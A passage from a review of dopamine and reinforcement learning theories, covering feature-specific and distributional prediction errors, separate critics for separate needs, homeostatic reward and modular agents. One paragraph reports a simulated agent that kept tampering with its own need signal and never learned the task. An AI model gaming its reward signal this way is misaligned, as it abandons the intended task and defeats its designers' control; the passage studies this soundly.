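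Some dopamine responses do not meet this requirement. In the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine varies with the direction of a turn but not with the reward error that the model would assign to the turn. Lee and colleagues at first suggested that dopamine has a separate role there, perhaps training an actor. In a later revision, they extended the model to action responses in the substantia nigra. They also acknowledge that the model alone does not explain why distant regions differ so much in their sensitivity to reward and punishment.

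Another difficulty is that dopamine neurons projecting to the dorsomedial striatum can have visual responses before any training. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* considers these responses consistent with the feature-specific model, because that part of the striatum receives direct input from the visual cortex. It also suggests the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, as another possible source. In the equation above, a feature with a weight of zero produces no response until a reward arrives. A response before training therefore fits only if the weight starts at a nonzero value, which the theory allows but doesn't explain.

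A single error could also explain some of the variety in the maze. Several papers, including *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, interpret activity that rises on the way to a goal as an ordinary reward prediction error. Simulations in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* show one way this could happen. If learned weights slowly leak back towards their starting values, the model never fully learns to predict the reward, and the remaining error grows as the reward approaches. Neurons whose activity ramps down are harder to explain this way, and so are neighbouring neurons with opposite responses.

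The assumption that the errors mix in the striatum also matters for behaviour. If they did not mix, each region would learn only from its own errors. A light that already predicted food could then block learning about a second light, but perhaps not about a sound, because the sound would have its own error. Lee and colleagues point out that such a learner, with several teaching signals and one reward, still works well in many situations.

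### Learning the spread of rewards

The feature-specific theory explains why dopamine neurons' responses vary before the outcome, and predicts that their responses to the reward itself will be similar. Distributional reinforcement learning starts from differences in how the neurons respond to the reward.

The idea comes from AI. An ordinary value prediction is an average, so a state that always gives a reward of 5 has the same value as one that gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. Since at least 2010, computer scientists have worked on programs that learn the whole spread of possible rewards, and since 2017 such programs have made large gains. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, learning the whole spread helped more than several other popular improvements did. It also helped a program control a simulated human body.

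Learning the spread probably helps even a program that still picks the action with the highest average, because predicting many quantities forces the network to describe its situation in more detail. In one comparison, researchers froze two networks that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man and tried to reconstruct the screen from each network's last layer. The network that had learned the spread gave a much better reconstruction.

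In the version of the idea that researchers apply to the brain, a learner keeps several value predictions instead of one. Each prediction has two learning rates, one for positive errors and one for negative errors. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and three cells predict the outcome.

- A pessimistic cell learns at a rate of 0.1 from positive errors and 0.4 from negative ones. It settles at 2. A reward of 10 raises the prediction by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the two cancel.
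- A neutral cell learns at the same rate from both, and settles at the average of 5.
- An optimistic cell has the pessimist's rates the other way round. It settles at 8, where a reward of 10 adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and a reward of 0 takes away 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

If the cue now brings a reward of 6, the errors are +4, +1 and −2, so the first two cells fire more and the third fires less in response to the same drop of juice. Had the cue always brought 5, all three cells would have learned to predict 5, because a sure reward leaves no positive and negative errors to balance. The spread of the cells' predictions therefore gives the rest of the brain a measure of how risky the cue is.

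Statisticians call the settling points expectiles. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) connects them to an economic theory in which people weigh disappointment more heavily than elation. The pessimistic cell's two learning rates correspond to someone for whom a disappointment counts four times as much as an equal pleasant surprise. All three cells still learn from the same scalar reward and differ only in how they respond to it.

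### Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons

In 2019, the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* still described the reward prediction error response as varying between neurons in only a single scalar parameter. In 2020, a team from the AI laboratory DeepMind and Harvard University proposed that the remaining differences were a distributional code. The team re-examined the recordings by Eshel and colleagues, in which one curve, scaled for each cell, had fitted nearly everything. They found that the good fit came mostly from responses to the larger drops of water.

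The first prediction is that each cell has its own reversal point, the reward size at which its firing neither speeds up nor slows down. In the worked example, the reversal points are 2, 5 and 8. In one mouse with 16 recorded cells, a drop of 5 microlitres made some cells fire significantly above their resting rate and others significantly below it. Noise alone would not produce such a consistent pattern. In simulations of ordinary learners with noisy cells, a cell's reversal point in one half of the trials had no relation to its reversal point in the other half.

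The second prediction links the reversal points to the learning rates. Cells with a high reversal point should respond more steeply to rewards above it than to rewards below it, and the recorded cells did. This result also counts against a simple alternative in which each cell adds a fixed bias to a shared error, because simulations of that alternative produced the opposite relation.

The third test used odours that announced water with a chance of 10%, 50% or 90%. In an ordinary learner, all cells should place the 50% odour at the same level relative to the other two. Some real neurons responded to it much as they did to the 90% odour, and others more as they did to the 10% odour. Differences in the mice's licking between sessions did not explain this variation. The team could also reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards in the task from the cells' responses.

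Similar signs have appeared outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys make diverse value predictions, which correlate with how the cells scale positive and negative errors. The cells also differed consistently in how quickly they learned from the two kinds of error. Measuring learning tests the theory more directly than the mouse recordings did, because the theory is about learning and the mice had already learned.

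### Doubts about the code

Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, acknowledge that others have proposed different explanations for the same dopamine data, and that some question whether the brain has a probabilistic code for value at all.

One problem is that the key correlation, between a cell's reversal point and its steepness, depends on the assumed shape of the response curve. A dopamine neuron's firing rises quickly with reward size at first and then flattens. Fitting straight lines to these curved responses can produce such a link in cells that have none, as the DeepMind and Harvard team showed in simulations. The team still found the link when it repeated its analysis with strongly curved functions, so this artefact probably does not explain it, but the result is less direct than the worked example suggests.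 Allowing each cell its own steepness also improved the predictions of firing only slightly, though consistently.

Because neurons can fire only so fast, cells with different reversal points might instead help report the size of a reward accurately. A set of scales with different ranges can weigh both letters and suitcases in much the same way. The cells would then vary as observed even if nothing downstream stored a spread of possible rewards.

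The wiring raises a further difficulty, because the pessimistic cell can settle at 2 only if its errors go back to its own prediction and not to the optimistic cell's. In the team's simulations, the code still worked with considerable mixing between these loops. When there was no link between each cell's errors and its own prediction, the learner did not acquire the spread, but an analyst could still find apparently different reversal points. Lee and colleagues argue that the broad branching of dopamine axons makes many fine, separate loops unlikely. Lowet and colleagues suggest that distinct types of dopamine neuron might form such loops with distinct types of striatal neuron. A conference poster, *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), attributes a distributional critic to neurons that do project broadly. Nobody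 has yet traced the connections that would settle the question.

### Whether the striatum stores the spread

A better test is to look for the spread of possible rewards in the part of the brain that should hold the predictions. Lowet and colleagues trained thirsty mice with six odours. Two odours meant no water, two meant 4 microlitres every time, and two meant either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The last two pairs have the same average reward and differ only in spread. The mice licked equally in anticipation of both, so any difference in brain activity was unlikely to reflect preference or movement.

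The researchers recorded from 13,997 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. The population responded more similarly to two odours that predicted the same spread of rewards than to two that predicted the same average reward but different spreads. The researchers also trained a decoder, a program that guesses the odour from the neurons' activity, to tell an odour that predicted a fixed reward from one that predicted a variable reward. The decoder did better than chance on the other pair of odours, so the population seems to represent spread separately from smell.

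The effect is small compared with the one for average reward. The pattern of activity that separated rewarded from unrewarded odours accounted for about 73% of the variation between odours, and the pattern that separated fixed from variable rewards accounted for 10%. The researchers found fewer individual neurons that tracked the variance than the neurons' preferences for particular smells alone would have produced. If the striatum encodes the variance, it does so across many cells.

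To test whether dopamine builds this representation, Lowet and colleagues injected a toxin on one side of the brain before training, which killed dopamine neurons that project to the lower, outer striatum. In the five mice that they could record on both sides, neurons on the damaged side distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours as well as neurons on the intact side did, but were worse at distinguishing odours that predicted fixed rewards from those that predicted variable ones. The distributional theory predicts this weaker coding of the spread, but the intact coding of the average is hard to reconcile with any theory in which dopamine teaches value. Lowet and colleagues offer three explanations: the toxin may have spared some neurons, the other hemisphere may have passed on the average, or the brain may not need dopamine to learn it. They call the last possibility more radical, and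 their experiment cannot rule it out.

The theory also suggests why the striatum has two main types of neuron. Dopamine strengthens the connections of D1 neurons mostly after positive errors, and those of D2 neurons mostly after negative ones, so D1 neurons should become optimists and D2 neurons pessimists. With the learning rates of the earlier example, an optimistic cell would settle at 5.2 for the variable odour and a pessimistic cell at 2.8, while both would settle at 4 for the fixed odour. In D1 neurons, the response to the variable odour should therefore be further from the "no water" response than the response to the fixed odour is. In D2 neurons, it should be nearer. Lowet and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested this with calcium imaging of 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons, each set from four mice, and the results agreed with both predictions. They then used light to excite or silence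 each type while the mouse waited for water. Of the codes they compared, the optimist–pessimist model and a closely related one best matched the changes in licking.

How the brain uses a spread to make a choice remains open. Lowet and colleagues speculate that successive stages of the basal ganglia compress the spread into one value before the animal acts. In that case, dozens of different predictions would be reduced to a single score, like the one an ordinary critic produces.

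### Spreads that differ by region

Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded 52 dopamine neurons in mice that had learned that a tone announced a reward, then labelled each cell to find its exact position (*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*). The firing of 16 neurons tracked the reward, 17 tracked licking, nine the tone and eight other movements, and some tracked more than one of these. Another 20 tracked none. Whether a neuron lay in the VTA or the substantia nigra made almost no difference.

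Sorting the neurons by their probable target was more informative. Avvisati and colleagues inferred each neuron's target from its position and the proteins it contained. Neurons that probably project to the outer striatum, both its upper and lower parts, had a wider range of responses to the expected reward than those that probably project to the dorsomedial striatum or the core of the nucleus accumbens. Recordings from dopamine axons in four mice showed a similar difference between these regions.

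The researchers then fitted a distributional model to each population, giving every neuron its own positive and negative learning rates. The simulated dorsomedial and accumbens populations estimated reward more accurately than a pool of all the neurons. The two outer populations consistently underestimated reward, so they would keep releasing dopamine for a reward the animal expected. Avvisati and colleagues conclude that each region's dopamine signal suits its function and that the inner regions are better placed to learn the value of states.

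The experiment is weak evidence for a distributional code, however, because the same reward always followed the tone. When a reward is certain, pessimistic and optimistic neurons should all learn the same prediction, and none should respond when the reward comes. The spread that Avvisati and colleagues measured must have another source, such as incomplete learning or activity related to licking. Feature-specific errors would also produce it, as in the example where two neurons had errors of 0.3 and −0.3 for a reward that they jointly predicted.

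Dopamine neurons may also differ in how strongly they discount later reward. Two cells with different discount factors (γ) can together distinguish rewards that one cell values equally. For a cell with a γ of 0.5, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25, the same as a reward of 2.5 one step away. For a cell with a γ of 0.9, the two are worth 7.29 and 2.25. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combine these differences in discounting with the spread of reward amounts. Sousa (2024) calls the method time-magnitude reinforcement learning and describes it as learning the joint distribution of rewards over size and delay, with a code that adapts to the rewards available.

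Joe Paton, the study's senior author, told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that the earlier distributional results excited the group because they suggested a simple way for a brain to judge risk. The group then asked whether single neurons might be sensitive to particular combinations of features of a future reward. The supplement by Sousa and colleagues lists 43 dopamine neurons identified with light, from six animals over 21 sessions, with at most six in any session. A map built from all these neurons therefore combines different sessions and animals, and the data don't show whether any one animal had the whole map available when it made a choice.

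### Telling one reward from several

In both theories, neurons differ because they process a shared reward differently. If the brain had separate reward functions, different outcomes would count as reward for different neurons. This difference should be clearest when an unexpected outcome arrives.

In the feature-specific model, every neuron receives the same share of the reward. In the distributional model, neurons differ in reversal point and steepness, but a larger reward always produces a larger response. Both models therefore predict that all neurons should rank any set of outcomes in the same order. If one neuron responds more to water than to an air puff, and another reliably responds more to the air puff, a single reward number cannot explain both by itself. Sounds and touches that arrive with the outcome can confound this test, because a neuron may respond to those instead. Varying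 the size of the water drop helps, because a neuron's response to the reward should grow with the drop, while its response to the click of the water valve should not.

The DeepMind and Harvard team analysed recordings that included VTA cells' responses to unexpected water and unexpected air puffs. The relative size of the two responses differed between cells, and a distributional learner with one reward reproduced this. Differences in ratio are therefore weak evidence for separate rewards, and only a reversed ranking of the two outcomes would be strong evidence. Neurons that project to the tail of the striatum appear to reverse the ranking, since they respond to air puffs and barely to water. We cannot tell from the maze recordings whether the VTA contains such neurons, because the mice received only water or a tone and a wait.

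A second test is a variant of the blocking experiment. Rats first learn that a light predicts food, and then the experimenter presents the light with a tone and gives water of equal value. With one reward, the light already predicts the right amount, so the total error is zero and the tone gains no value. If food and water had separate rewards and errors, the water would be a complete surprise and the tone would gain value. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which one outcome substitutes for another in this way, and treat them as evidence for a common scale. The experimenter has to measure the tone's value, because rats also learn which reward arrived even when the value is unchanged. A failure of blocking would be weak evidence for separate rewards, because a learner with one reward and unmixed feature errors also fails to block across channels.

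A third test is to change a need, for example by letting a mouse drink its fill. If the brain uses a single reward, the response to water should then fall in all dopamine neurons, but if it uses several, only in those that serve thirst.

Damage to a group of neurons should also impair learning about particular features, whatever outcome follows them, if the neurons carry the errors for those features. If they carry a separate reward, the damage should instead impair learning about one outcome, whatever cue comes first. In the mice of Zafiri and colleagues, losing tail dopamine impaired learning about shocks but not about reward, roughly as expected if the tail carried a separate reward. The mice still learned to fear the chamber, though, so the tail cannot supply the brain's only signal for danger.

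## Separate predictions for separate needs

A thirsty mouse learns that a port gives water, then drinks its fill somewhere else. Animals often adjust to such a change without going back to the port, but a learner that stored only one value for the port would have to return to correct it. One explanation is that animals keep separate predictions for food, water, safety and company, and combine them according to what they need.

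### One value prediction for each kind of reward

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner with a separate critic for each kind of reward. The food critic receives only food as reward, the water critic receives only water, and each learns from its own temporal-difference error.

The body's state supplies a weight for each kind of reward, which is large when the animal needs it and small when it doesn't. The learner applies these weights only when it wants an overall value:

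value = sum over kinds of reward of (need_i × value_i)

This gives the same value as a single critic that learned from the weighted sum of the rewards, until a need changes. Suppose cue A predicts 4 units of food and cue B predicts 3 units of water. A rat is hungry and hardly thirsty, so its needs are 1 for food and 0.2 for water, which makes A worth 4 and B worth 0.6. It then eats a dry meal, and its needs become 0.1 and 1. A is now worth 0.4 and B is worth 3, although the rat has learned nothing new about either cue.

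A single critic has stored only the totals, 4 and 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.2, each visit closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the critic needs about 11 visits to each cue to close 90% of the initial gap.

| After the meal | Cue A (food) | Cue B (water) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critics, at once | 0.4 | 3 |
| Single critic, at once | 4 | 0.6 |
| Single critic, after 4 visits to each cue | 1.9 | 2.0 |
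| Single critic, after 11 visits to each cue | 0.7 | 2.8 |

These figures assume that the rat visits both cues equally often. A rat that always went to the cue with the higher stored value would go for food 13 more times before trying the water.

The feature-predicting learner of Gardner and colleagues adjusts just as fast, because it also multiplies stored predictions by current rewards, but it stores far more numbers. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, separate critics store 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, and a full successor representation stores 36 × 36 = 1,296. Millidge and colleagues found that separate critics and the successor representation did about equally well when the valuable object kept changing, and that both beat a single critic. But separate critics can adjust to fewer kinds of change because they store less. A rat that falls ill after eating chocolate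 needs to lower the value of chocolate alone, and a critic for food in general can't do that.

### Sudden changes of need

Rats can adjust to a need they have never felt. Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with two levers. One lever appeared before a sugar solution in the mouth, and the other before a very salty, unpleasant one. The researchers then injected drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, although salt had been unpleasant every time they had tasted it. A single critic would have learned a negative value for that lever, so it would predict avoidance until the rat tasted salt again. With separate critics, the rat has already learned how much salt follows the lever, and only the weight on that prediction changes. Millidge and colleagues have to assume that rats have a built-in critic for salt. That is plausible for salt, which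 the body needs, but less so for an arbitrary reward.

Dopamine can change just as fast. In an experiment Papageorgiou and colleagues published in 2016, rats pressed one lever for food and another for sugar. Before some sessions, the rats could have as much as they wanted of one reward but none of the other. The researchers measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens with voltammetry, which detects the chemical with a fine electrode. On the first trial, dopamine was lower after the lever for the unwanted reward came out than after the other lever did, before the rat had earned any of the unwanted reward in that session. When a lever delivered four times the usual amount, dopamine rose only if the rat still wanted that reward.

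The drop on the first trial rules out a critic that stores one number for each lever and ignores the body. It does not show that different neurons carry the errors for food and sugar, because the electrode picks up dopamine from all the axons nearby. Millidge and colleagues compared these data with the sum of their model's errors, and they set the model's levels of need after feeding to fit the same data. A brain that computed a single up-to-date value by planning ahead would also produce the drop.

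To explain the response to extra food, Millidge and colleagues multiply each error by the corresponding need, so a sated animal learns slowly. There is some evidence for this from an experiment in which fish chose a stimulus more often if they had first encountered it when hungry rather than sated. But the change fits badly with the salt experiment. Rats with little need for salt should learn little about which lever brings it, yet the rats in that experiment had evidently learned it well.

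### Whether dopamine neurons share one scale

The best evidence for a common scale is still the experiment by Lak and colleagues, in which the responses of dopamine neurons followed monkeys' preferences between different kinds of reward. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, because a reward's worth depends on what it does for the animal. As *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* argues, a signal that trains the animal to maximise reward should therefore follow subjective value instead of physical amount. The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* reports that the responses also follow monkeys' preferences for information.

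*Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* tested subjective value more finely by having two monkeys make bids. In recordings from 268 probable dopamine neurons, the later, value-related part of the response to a cue tracked the value revealed by the monkey's bid on each trial. The cues signaled different amounts of reward, so the experiment shows that the signal is subjective but doesn't test whether different kinds of reward merge into one signal.

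The test with different kinds of reward is smaller than its influence suggests. Lak and colleagues analysed 77 neurons from two monkeys with juices and risky rewards, but only 19 neurons from one monkey with juice and food. Millidge and colleagues re-analysed those 19. The monkey saw one of five pictures, each of which signalled a certain amount of juice or banana. Its two favourites were the largest drink (0.9 millilitres) and the largest piece of banana (1.5 grams). If all the neurons carried the same error, a neuron that responded strongly to one of these pictures should also have responded strongly to the other. Instead, the correlation across neurons was slightly below zero, lower than in any of 1,000 repetitions in which the researchers shuffled the two sets of trials.

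All 19 neurons responded more to pictures that announced more valuable rewards, as Lak and colleagues had reported. In seven of them, the strength of this effect also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana, and only about one such neuron would be expected by chance. One neuron fired below its resting rate when the picture announced the large piece of banana. Another neuron, recorded on the same day, followed overall value regardless of reward type, so a shift in the monkey's preferences between days can't explain the difference. *Reward-Bases*, the 2023 preprint of this work by Millidge, Song and colleagues, reported 13 selective neurons using a different statistical test and time window, so the exact number depends on the analysis.

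Most of the neurons mixed the two errors in different proportions, which conflicts with the simplest wiring, where each dopamine neuron serves one need and projects to its own patch of striatum. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network in which dopamine neurons carried random mixtures and connected to the striatum at random. As the network learned, each striatal neuron came to project more strongly to the dopamine neurons that projected to it. After training, the network's total output was close to the correct value both when only juice mattered and when only banana mattered. The network also needs a way to signal hunger and thirst to the striatum. They propose that the slow background activity of dopamine neurons carries the need, while their bursts carry the error.

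The re-analysis does not establish separate rewards, because it covered responses to the pictures, not to the food and drink. A cue can produce different responses in different neurons even when there is only one reward, as in the feature-specific model of Lee and colleagues. Millidge and colleagues checked whether the neurons just preferred certain pictures, and found that a combination of value and reward type described the data more simply. But a feature such as "juice is coming" could still split a single prediction error among the neurons. Measuring responses to unexpected juice and unexpected banana would be a better test.

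Another kind of experiment supports separate channels. Grove and colleagues (2022) infused food or water directly into the stomach, which removes pictures, tastes and licking from the comparison. Food and water increased the background firing of separate groups of dopamine neurons, and a neuron's response to food did not predict its response to water. Other work has found that distinct but overlapping populations respond to food and to social rewards. However, the infusions changed slow background activity, while most theories treat brief bursts as the teaching signal.

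### Several predictions behind one error

Predictions can be separate even if the errors that dopamine neurons signal are not. Separate predictions would help explain why these neurons don't dip at the usual reward time when the reward has already come early. Modellers had assumed that the reward marks the end of the trial and resets every expectation. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area*, tested that assumption in rats by changing the flavour of the early reward.

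Eight rats chose between two wells. One gave a drop of chocolate or vanilla milk after half a second, and the other gave a drop of the other flavour after three seconds. Both wells then gave a drop of water at five seconds, so the milk never marked the end of a trial. The rats liked the two flavours equally. For example, if a well had been giving vanilla at three seconds, the researchers moved the vanilla forward to half a second in some blocks of trials and replaced it with chocolate at half a second in others.

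When the vanilla came early, the neurons' firing did not dip at three seconds. When chocolate came early, they fired less at three seconds on the first trial, as though the rat had taken the chocolate for a bonus and still expected its vanilla. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons have access to several predictions at once, each about a particular reward at a particular time. The two kinds of block differed only on that first trial, roughly as one would expect if the rats learned quickly, but this leaves little data.

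The same 120 neurons responded about equally to unexpected chocolate and unexpected vanilla. Their prediction errors seem to use one scale, although the predictions behind them are separate. Millidge and colleagues suggest that neurons become selective only when the rewards differ more, as food and drink do. Two flavours of milk satisfy the same needs, so a learner with separate critics for food and water would not distinguish the flavours either.

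### Songbirds and fruit flies

Jesse Goldberg's laboratory at Cornell University played noise over particular syllables as male zebra finches sang, so that the birds seemed to hear themselves make mistakes. Dopamine neurons that project to the song area of the striatum fired less after a distorted syllable and more when a syllable that was often distorted was left undistorted. This is the pattern of a prediction error, but the error concerns the quality of the song, not food or drink.

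When the male was courting a female, his dopamine responses to song errors weakened, and her calls during his song triggered dopamine responses in the song area instead. In terms of reward bases, courtship lowers the weight on singing well and raises the weight on the female's answer. Because the same area received both signals, the results don't fit a scheme in which each pathway always serves one drive. They also don't fit a single signal broadcast to every pathway, because in birds that were alone, two pathways responded to water but only the one leading to the song area responded to song errors.

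In fruit flies, the wiring separates the signals. Flies learn about odours in the mushroom body, a structure divided into compartments. Each compartment has its own dopamine neurons and output neurons, which connect mostly to each other. Different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and each group seems to be necessary for learning about its own kind of outcome. Millidge and colleagues regard this as an almost exact match for the simplest version of their model, which has one critic and one error for each need. Flies have no cortex, so an animal evidently doesn't need one to adjust its behaviour to hunger or thirst.

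Dopamine neurons in flies also respond to movement and novelty, which is harder to explain if each need has its own dedicated channel. In 2021, Linnie Jiang and Ashok Litwin-Kumar modelled the mushroom body without specifying in advance what its dopamine neurons should signal. They fixed the broad wiring and used an optimisation procedure to find dopamine activity that solved a set of learning tasks. The model neurons came to respond to many different things, and the reward prediction error appeared as a pattern across the population. Separate compartments therefore don't prove that there are separate rewards, although the fly neurons' preference for particular outcomes is more direct evidence that there are.

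### Rewards that come from the body's needs

Reward bases take the needs as given. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014, explains how a need could turn an event into a reward. The body has a preferred level, or set point, for each internal quantity, such as water or blood sugar. The theory combines the distances from all the set points into one number, called the drive in this literature, and defines reward as the reduction in that number:

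reward = drive before − drive after

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, used this version of the drive:

drive = √(sum over needs of distance⁴)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 2 units short of water. Its drive is √(4⁴ + 2⁴), or about 16.5. One unit of food would lower it to √(3⁴ + 2⁴), or about 9.8, for a reward of 6.6. One unit of water would lower it only to about 16.0, for a reward of 0.5. Food that takes the animal past its set point is a punishment.

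Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable, a result that *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) restates. Adding up the discounted rewards shows why. Each later drive appears twice, as the "after" of one step and the "before" of the next, and most of it cancels:

total discounted reward = first drive − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later drives)

The animal can't change its first drive, so it can get more reward only by keeping the later drives low. With discounting, it also does best to return to the set points by the shortest route.

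This theory includes many needs but only one scalar reward. Its critic can adjust quickly if it receives the state of the body as an input, because it can then learn one value for the water port when the animal is thirsty and another when it isn't. But the animal must have visited the port in both conditions, or be able to generalise from similar ones. The rats in the salt experiment had never lacked salt, so it isn't obvious why such a learner would respond correctly the first time.

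The total reward is limited because the drive can't fall below zero, but this limit doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing one thing without end. *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes a simulated agent that could tamper with the signal for one of its needs. The best policy would have tampered once or twice per episode and still completed the task. A standard learning algorithm kept tampering and never learned the task, even though the reward from tampering was provably capped.

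### One learner for each need

Dulberg and colleagues asked whether an agent does better with one learner trained on the combined reward or with a separate learner for each need. They built a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and an agent that could see only the squares around it. The agent had four internal levels that fell slowly and rose when it stood on the matching resource. All four levels started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its levels fell.

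The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action, and it learned from the combined drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one level. All four saw the same surroundings and internal levels. The modular agent added up the four networks' estimates for each action and chose the action with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable connections, and both used the discount factor that worked best for the single learner.

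The researchers varied the length of the early period of random moves from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner needed a long period, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves. The researchers' explanation is that when the water network determines the move, the agent visits places the food network would not have led it to, and the food network learns about them. A single learner has to move at random to get this experience.

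Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above any level the agents had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of its own and did not clearly recover.

The formulas suggest another explanation for that failure. A level of 20 is 15 units from its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which is far larger than the other terms under the square root. If a second need then goes from 2 units away to 1, with the other two at their set points, the single learner's reward is about 0.03, but the matching network in the modular agent still gets 2² − 1² = 3. If the simulation followed the printed formula, the single learner's reward was close to zero, and any learner with that reward would have struggled. The two agents also had slightly different goals, because the sum of the modular agent's four rewards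 is not the single learner's reward.

The grid task may also have favoured modularity. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its size. An agent that sees only the neighbouring squares and looks a few steps ahead has to find distant resources largely by luck, which makes the built-in exploration of a modular agent unusually useful.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the fuller study by the same team, compared the two designs in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped with changing surroundings. They also balanced their needs better than the other design did as the number of conflicting needs grew, which the team attributes to this exploration and to more efficient representations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes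 the modules as independent learners that compete when the agent selects an action. The results show that such a design can work well, but without dopamine data they can't show that brains use it.

### When separate learners give bad advice

Adding up the estimates of separate learners can lead to the wrong choice, even if every estimate is correct. The preprint *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) shows this with two juices that an animal values equally. The animal first goes left or right, then makes a second choice. The most it can get is 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right, but the summed estimates are 5 for both, so it chooses at random.

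These numbers would arise if, for example, the left path led to a choice between 7 millilitres of the first juice and 3 of the second, and the right path to a choice between 1 of the first and 9 of the second. Each juice has a weight of one half. On the left, the learner for the first juice expects 7 and the learner for the second expects 3, so the weighted sum is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. But the animal can have only one of the two drinks, so it gets at most 3.5. The sum is too high because each learner assumes it will control the second choice. The learners in the modular agent of Dulberg and colleagues make the same assumption.

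Reward bases avoid this mistake because each critic predicts what will follow from the animal's actual behaviour, but this causes another problem when needs keep changing. While the animal pursues the second juice, its path no longer leads to the first, so the critic for the first juice learns low values for the shared states along the way. When the animal wants the first juice again, it has to relearn part of what it knew. In the example of the two cues, the change is instant only because each cue leads straight to its reward.

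Mahajan and Seymour propose that the animal maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of acting. The value of a state is then a soft maximum of its action values:

value of state = τ × log(average over default actions of exp(action value ÷ τ))

The constant τ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 0, and the default is to take each half the time. With τ = 1, the state is worth 3.3, and with τ = 0.1 it is worth 3.9, closer to the best action's 4. The learner has a separate set of values for each reward and can combine the sets with a weighted soft maximum. The result is provably optimal for a combined reward, so the separate sets no longer lead to conflicting choices of action.

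The combined reward in that proof is also a soft maximum, not a weighted sum. If food and water count equally and τ = 1, a place with food worth 4 and water worth 4 has a combined reward of 4, and a place with only the food has 3.3. A weighted sum would give 4 and 2. Finding water along with the food would therefore add much less reward under the soft maximum than under a weighted sum. Mahajan and Seymour also tested a version that adds the rewards, and report that it too beat adding up ordinary estimates.

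In a simulated four-room building with three goals, where the valuable goal changed every 1,000 episodes, their learner collected more reward than the alternatives. The successor representation did worst at returning to an earlier goal, because its predictions reflected the route the agent had been taking.

Mahajan and Seymour also use the penalty to explain the tail of the striatum. In multi-step versions of their algorithm, the error includes the penalty as a measure of how far the animal's behaviour departs from its default. If the default slowly follows what the animal does, this measure shrinks with practice, much like the action prediction error of Greenstreet and colleagues. In this account, the tail carries threat errors when there is danger and this habit-related term when there isn't. However, the penalty compares the probabilities of all the actions in a state, so it is the same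 size whichever way the mouse turns. The proposal would need something extra to explain why the response in the tail was largest for turns towards the opposite side.

Existing dopamine experiments with several rewards can't distinguish between these learning rules, because in most of them a cue leads directly to a reward, and the rules then make the same predictions. Recording dopamine while an animal makes two choices in a row, with its preference between two juices changing from time to time, would show which rule fits better. If the critics learn from the animal's actual behaviour, the dopamine response to a cue for the less preferred juice should weaken while the animal pursues the other one, and should still be weak when its preference changes back.

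## When several goals can be written as one reward

The learners in the last section combined several needs in different ways, but each ended up with one number per action before choosing. A designer could ask whether the separate rewards were necessary, or whether an ordinary learner with one well-chosen reward would have pursued the same goals. This is a mathematical question, and its answer does not depend on how brains work.

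### Two claims about reward

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton, who had helped to develop temporal-difference learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field.

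*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) makes a different claim, that intelligence and its abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about their location. The paper's main example from AI is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, and in doing so discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. This claim could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false, because a learner might become intelligent by pursuing one goal even if no reward can express some other goal.

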